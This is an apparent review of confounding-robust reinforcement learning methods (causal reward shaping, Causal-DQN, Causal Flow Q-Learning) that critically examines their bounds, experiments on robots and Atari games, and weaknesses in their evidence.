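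For the machine that receives new material at every step, the upper bound computed from the operator's log is 5.81 on the best value when the machine is working, and the value is 0 when it is broken. With these numbers as potentials, a step earns 1 + 0.9 × 5.81 − 5.81 = 0.42 if the machine keeps working and 1 − 5.81 = −4.81 if it breaks. Without shaping, both steps earn 1, and the agent learns how much a breakdown reduces its future reward only from the unrewarded steps that follow.

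Another advantage of using an upper bound as the potential is that an agent whose estimates all start at zero is optimistic about everything it hasn't tried. The shaped Q* can never be above zero, because the potential is at least as large as the true value. Here the shaped Q* is −2.24 for low speed and −2.88 for high speed.

In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) compute such potentials for episodes of H steps by running the upper-bound recursion backwards from the last step. If there are several logs, the method uses the lowest upper bound for each state. Unlike deconfounded optimistic value iteration, it doesn't need a record of the confounder.

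Their example is a robot that crosses a hallway in small or big steps. When the robot is unstable, the step size it needs varies at random. One demonstrator always senses the right size and uses it, and another always uses the wrong one. The log does not contain the right size. The values at the start of the hallway are:

| | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| True best value | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary estimate from the competent demonstrator's log | 10 | 10 |
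| Ordinary estimate from the incompetent demonstrator's log | −23 | −42 |
| Causal upper bound | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The causal bound is much too high in both states, but the difference between the states, 0.5, is exactly right, and shaping without discounting depends only on differences between potentials. The ordinary estimates would not reward the robot for becoming stable, or would even penalise it. In general, the theory guarantees only that each potential is high enough, so the differences may be wrong, which could slow the agent's learning but would not change which policy is best.

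The learning algorithm, Q-UCB Shaping, updates its estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + φ(s') − φ(s) + V(s') + bonus]

The learning rate α is (H + 1)/(H + t) when the agent has tried the action t times in that state and at that point in the episode. The bonus is proportional to 1/√t, and V(s') is the highest estimate for the next state, capped at that state's potential. Li and colleagues prove a regret bound that sums over state-action pairs. Most terms grow with H⁶, as they do without shaping. For pairs that the potentials show to be clearly bad, the terms grow only with H⁵, so they are ten times smaller in ten-step episodes. The number of pairs that benefit depends on the problem.

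In practice, the algorithm skips any action that never occurs in the log for a given state, which can invalidate the bound. Suppose an operator always ran the machine fast. The log would give the correct value of running fast, 2.17, but no information about running slowly. The algorithm would then compute an upper bound of 2.17, although running slowly is worth 3.57.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in four grid worlds with random wind that only the demonstrators could sense. In an empty grid, it did about as well as shaping with ordinary value estimates. In three grids with lava, it was the only method that quickly found the best route. One demonstrator had crossed a risky passage only when the air was still, so ordinary estimates overrated the passage for an agent that couldn't sense the wind. The version without shaping also did badly, but this comparison is less informative because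 that version assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with very high estimates, whereas most steps in these grids give a reward of −0.1.

### Continuous actions

A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as the torque on each joint, and the exact bounds are useless for such actions. The probability that the demonstrator chose exactly a given torque is zero, so the upper bound puts all its weight on the best case and equals r_max/(1 − γ) in every state.

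Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, therefore replace several parts of the recursion:

- A Gaussian density, fitted to the logged actions, replaces the probability of an action.
- An average over logged actions replaces the maximum over actions, on the assumption that the demonstrator was competent.
- The best state that the agent might reach nearby replaces the best state overall. A second Gaussian model, also fitted to the log, predicts the nearby states.

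Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units of measurement. A normal density with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, peaks at about 4. The model of nearby states is also trained on the confounded log. The result may be a useful potential, but it isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

The test used six simulated robots and hands, with 18 combinations of sensor readings hidden from the learner but available to the demonstrators. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with the shaping terms added to its rewards. On a one-legged hopping robot, SAC scores about 3,300 with full information. When it could not sense the angle of the thigh, it scored 1,450 without causal shaping and 2,762 with it.

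The table shows scores relative to SAC with the same readings hidden and no shaping. Two alternatives obtained their potentials from the same logs without accounting for confounding, one using conservative Q-learning and the other using T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with causal shaping | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| SAC with T-REX shaping | 0.96 | 0.98 |
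| SAC with conservative Q-learning shaping | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SAC with memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |

Causal shaping had the highest score in 8 of the 18 combinations and beat plain SAC in 15. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. One combination, in which four of the hopping robot's speeds were hidden, accounts for much of the average gain. The shaped agent's score there was 1,442, but with a standard deviation of 1,449, while plain SAC scored 372. Without this combination, the mean falls from 1.29 to 1.14.

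In the same combination, SAC with memory scored 3,468 without any log. An agent that remembers recent positions can work out its speed, so it can recover the hidden information. Memory also helped greatly on the simulated cheetah but failed on the more complex robots. These tasks do not match the theory, which assumes that hidden variables are drawn afresh at every step, because joint angles and speeds carry over from one step to the next.

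The shaping in these tests also departs slightly from the formula that preserves the best policy. Juliani and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for the task but 1 for the shaping term. The agent therefore gets a small extra reward for staying in states with high potential, which could change the best policy. They multiplied the shaping term by a factor between 0.001 and 1, tuned for each robot. They name choosing this factor as one of the main difficulties. Another is estimating what would have happened after actions the demonstrator rarely took.

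### Causal-DQN

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the lower bound to learn to play Atari video games from a demonstrator. Their method, Causal-DQN, modifies DQN, whose neural network takes in the screen and estimates a value for each action. After a recorded step from s to s' with action a and reward r, ordinary DQN updates only the estimate for a. Causal-DQN sets a target for every possible action x:

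- r + γ max_a' Q(s', a') if x is the recorded action a
- r_min + γ min_s* max_a' Q(s*, a') for every other action

The algorithm then adjusts the network towards all these targets. Averaged over many steps, the targets match the lower-bound recursion for Q*. The minimum over s* should cover every state, but the algorithm takes the lowest estimate from only a random sample of states. The sample can miss the worst state, which makes the lower bound too high.

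The demonstrator saw the whole screen in colour and had a memory. The learners saw the last four frames in grey, with part of each screen masked. In Pong, for instance, the mask hid the opponent's paddle and the score. Each agent trained for 1 million steps in each of twelve games, with five random seeds. The average scores, as a share of the demonstrator's, were:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
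| Causal-DQN | 1.04 |
| DQN that played the masked games itself | 0.13 |
| DQN trained on the demonstrator's play | 0.10 |
| The same with memory | 0.09 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. In Pong, it reached the maximum score of 21. In Gopher, the player protects carrots from a tunnelling animal. The demonstrator tracked the animal's movements underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the tunnel, so it waited near the centre and reacted when a hole appeared. It scored 7,327, compared with the demonstrator's 5,481.

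The gap between 1.04 and 0.13 partly reflects when training stopped. Li and colleagues note that the DQN that plays for itself usually starts to improve after about 3 million steps. They conclude that Causal-DQN needs a third as many steps, but 3 million is when the other agent starts to learn, not when it catches up. Causal-DQN also learns by watching an expert, while the other agent has to discover the game alone. The comparison shows that a good player's data are valuable, even with part of the screen missing, but not that the confounding correction makes them valuable.

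### Is the agent correcting for confounding or copying?

The DQN trained on the demonstrator's play is the more relevant comparison, because it had the same kind of data as Causal-DQN. Its failure could be due to confounding, but it could also be because a good player makes few bad moves, so the data contain little evidence that those moves are bad. Ordinary DQN can overestimate such moves and then choose them, even if the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw.

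Some of the masks make this second explanation more likely. In six of the games, Li and colleagues describe the mask as covering only the score and the remaining lives. These can indicate the level of difficulty, but they usually have little influence on what happens next. A hidden variable that affects only the demonstrator's choice does not bias the estimates. Yet in these six games the DQN trained on the demonstrator's play averaged only 0.21 of the demonstrator's score, according to the published table. Some confounding may remain, since the demonstrator also had a memory and saw colour. Training the same agents without masks would have helped separate the two explanations.

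Causal-DQN avoids actions the demonstrator rarely took because its lower bound favours common ones, as it did in the impatient operator's log. Suppose the worst-case target is −10, and the demonstrator moved left on 70 per cent of visits to a state and right on 30 per cent. If the average target is 5 for left and 15 for right, the lower bounds are 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 and 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 10 = −2.5, so the agent moves left. It would move right only if the average target for right were above 25. When the worst case is very bad, the agent will mostly copy the demonstrator's most frequent action.

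The natural comparison is therefore behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action and involves no rewards or Bellman equation. Li and colleagues used only versions of DQN as baselines. They did not include behaviour cloning or a standard pessimistic offline method, such as conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. So the tests do not show whether Causal-DQN does anything that these simpler methods would not.

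An agent can beat the demonstrator just by copying it. If a player sometimes makes random mistakes, an agent that always takes the player's most frequent action in each situation would do better than the player. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant features of the screen, which the masks removed. Removing them would help a behaviour-cloning agent too.

A second experiment with a much stronger demonstrator is also consistent with copying. Causal-DQN's scores rose in seven games and fell in four, but its average relative to the demonstrator fell to 0.55. Its Boxing score fell from 71.5 to −16.9 because the mask hid the right half of the ring, where the new demonstrator fought. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, the agent reached the maximum score of 100. The method can learn only from what the demonstrator does in the visible part of the screen.

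The guarantee behind the lower bound is also doubtful in these games because the hidden variables persist from one step to the next, as with the robots' joints. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves only a short distance between steps, and the score stays the same until someone wins a point. The data were not purely observational either, since the detailed version of the algorithm replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones.

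### Causal Flow Q-Learning

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the lower bound to robot arms with continuous actions. They start from an existing method, Flow Q-Learning, which has three parts:

- A flow policy imitates the demonstrator. It turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps, so it can reproduce several different ways of doing a task.
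- Several networks, called critics, estimate Q.
- The target policy looks for actions with high estimates but pays a penalty for moving away from the imitated actions.

The causal version changes what the target policy tries to maximise. In place of the critics' average, it uses

D(s, a) × (average of the critics) + (1 − D(s, a)) × (lowest critic).

D is the output of another network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the imitated actions from the target policy's actions. D stands in for the probability P(a | s), and the lowest critic's estimate stands in for the value of the worst state.

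The guarantee no longer holds after these substitutions. The critics still learn from the ordinary Bellman update, with the logged reward and next state, so confounding biases them all in the same direction. If two critics used the machine operator's log to learn the value of always running fast, both would converge to 4.10, and so would their minimum. The true value is 2.17, and the causal lower bound is 0.80. More data would bring the critics closer together, which would remove the pessimism but not the bias.

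Slides by Li, Zhang and Bareinboim on *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* describe the critics as different possible "realities" behind one dataset. But the critics differ because of their random starting values, mostly on actions that are rare in the data, and nothing in the training makes them differ in the ways that confounding allows. Taking the lowest critic's estimate therefore discourages unfamiliar actions, as other pessimistic offline methods do.

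The discriminator is not a good substitute for P(a | s) either. If the target policy matched the imitated one exactly, the best possible discriminator would output ½ for every action, common or rare.

The tests used 25 tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The demonstrators knew the exact positions of the arm and the objects, while the learners had only small images in which some of this information was blurred or blocked. This mismatch was already part of the benchmark, which makes it more realistic than one created with a mask. Li and colleagues measure its effect by comparing agents that learn from images with agents that learn from exact positions, and find that success falls by up to almost 80 per cent. This drop overstates the effect of confounding, because learning from images is harder even without it.

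The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the seven methods, each averaged over four seeds and the five tasks in a group:

| Task group | IQL | ReBRAC | IQN | Flow Q-Learning | Causal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 64 | 82 | 58 | 65 | 81 |
| Two cubes | 11 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Scene | 26 | 28 | 41 | 41 | 43 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 2 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 26 |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 0 | 5 | 13 | 11 | 13 |

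Averaged over all the tasks, the causal version raises the success rate of Flow Q-Learning from about 29 to 35 per cent, a relative increase of about 20 per cent (misstated as 120 per cent in one passage). However, ReBRAC is one point ahead of the causal version with one cube, IQL ties with it on two cubes, and IQN ties with it on the 4 × 4 puzzle. The description of the results in the paper's text as "best or near-best" is therefore more accurate than the claim in the published table's caption that the method "consistently outperforms all baselines across the task groups".

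About half of the total gain over Flow Q-Learning comes from the one-cube tasks. ReBRAC, which keeps its policy close to the demonstrator's and has no causal component, does as well on those tasks. This suggests that staying closer to the data may explain much of the gain. The comparison is better than the one for Causal-DQN because it includes strong offline methods, but it lacks plain behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues also tuned the new components of their method but ran the other methods with recommended settings.

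In an appendix, Li and colleagues report results on ten tasks, separate from the 25, in which a simulated ant walks through a maze. On the five tasks in a medium-sized maze, the causal version averaged 43 per cent, compared with 38 for Flow Q-Learning, 84 for IQL and 87 for ReBRAC. Li and colleagues suggest that simpler policies suit these tasks better.

The agents also continued to learn by acting. The causal version then did 8 per cent better than Flow Q-Learning on average and was the first method to solve one of the 4 × 4 puzzle tasks completely. For some tasks, training switched back to the ordinary objective once the agents began acting, because an agent's own actions depend only on what it sees and so are not confounded. For the puzzle, training used the causal objective for old data and the ordinary one for new data.

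### Benchmark environments

Each of these papers created its own tests or adapted existing ones, which makes the methods hard to compare. In their survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues identify the lack of standard benchmarks as a weakness of the whole field, and contribute eleven environments with open-source code:

- Three versions of a pole-balancing task contain misleading features that predict the best action in training but become noise in the test.
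- Four games have a hidden variable that stays fixed for a whole episode.
- Three one-step decision problems have confounded logs.
- One environment adds visual distractions.

Only the three one-step problems involve learning from a confounded log. The agent makes a single decision in each, so there is no next state and no need for a Bellman equation. None of the eleven environments tests whether a method can correct the error that builds up over many steps.

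The survey's offline method, PACE, was tested on these three problems. In one of them, the best dose of a drug is 1 − u, where u is the patient's hidden sensitivity. The physician in the log chooses doses based on a biased estimate of u, and the log also contains an unbiased but noisy measurement. PACE gives the policy this measurement. Across the three problems, PACE's average reward was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for a policy without the measurement.

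The comparison mainly shows that the measurement is useful. A policy that knows roughly how sensitive a patient is can choose a better dose, even if the log contains no confounding. Isolating the benefit of causal adjustment would require giving both policies the measurement. The comparison of estimates of a policy's value has the same problem, but its result is still of practical interest because the average error was about 0.20 with the measurement and 0.39 without it.

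In the four games with a fixed hidden variable, an agent that used its history to infer the variable succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time, while a standard agent without memory succeeded 74.7 per cent. These agents chose their own actions, so the results show that memory helps, but not whether correcting for confounding in logged data does.

### Real logs, replication and deployment

The four papers on causal Bellman bounds report no tests on real logs, such as intensive-care records, no use in a deployed system, and no replication by an independent group. Mingxuan Li and Elias Bareinboim co-wrote all four, so the evidence for these methods comes from one group of researchers testing their own algorithms in simulators.

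Other methods for confounded data have come closer to practical use. They have been applied to real logs of ride-hailing coupons and sepsis treatment, but neither application included a trial of the policies.

In a simulator, researchers can run the learned policy and measure its true value. With a real log, they would have to estimate that value from the same confounded data or run an experiment.

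Hospital records would also be a harder test of the bounds than a video game. If physicians choose among 25 combinations of doses, the average combination occurs on only 4 per cent of steps. The log doesn't show what that combination would have done on the other 96 per cent, so its lower bound is close to the worst case. The bound is most informative when physicians nearly always choose the same treatment for patients with the same recorded condition, but choosing treatments by the bound would then mostly reproduce what physicians already do.

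In the Atari paper, Li and colleagues argue that hidden confounding also affects robots that learn from internet videos and language models that learn from human feedback. People's preferences may depend on moods and social norms that the data don't contain. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test the method in either case, and a game with part of the screen masked is weak evidence about them.

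Checking the Atari results would not take much compute. Li and colleagues report about two hours of training per game and seed on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, so twelve games with five seeds would take about 120 hours. Another group could add behaviour cloning, conservative Q-learning and a version without masks, each of which would take a similar amount of time.
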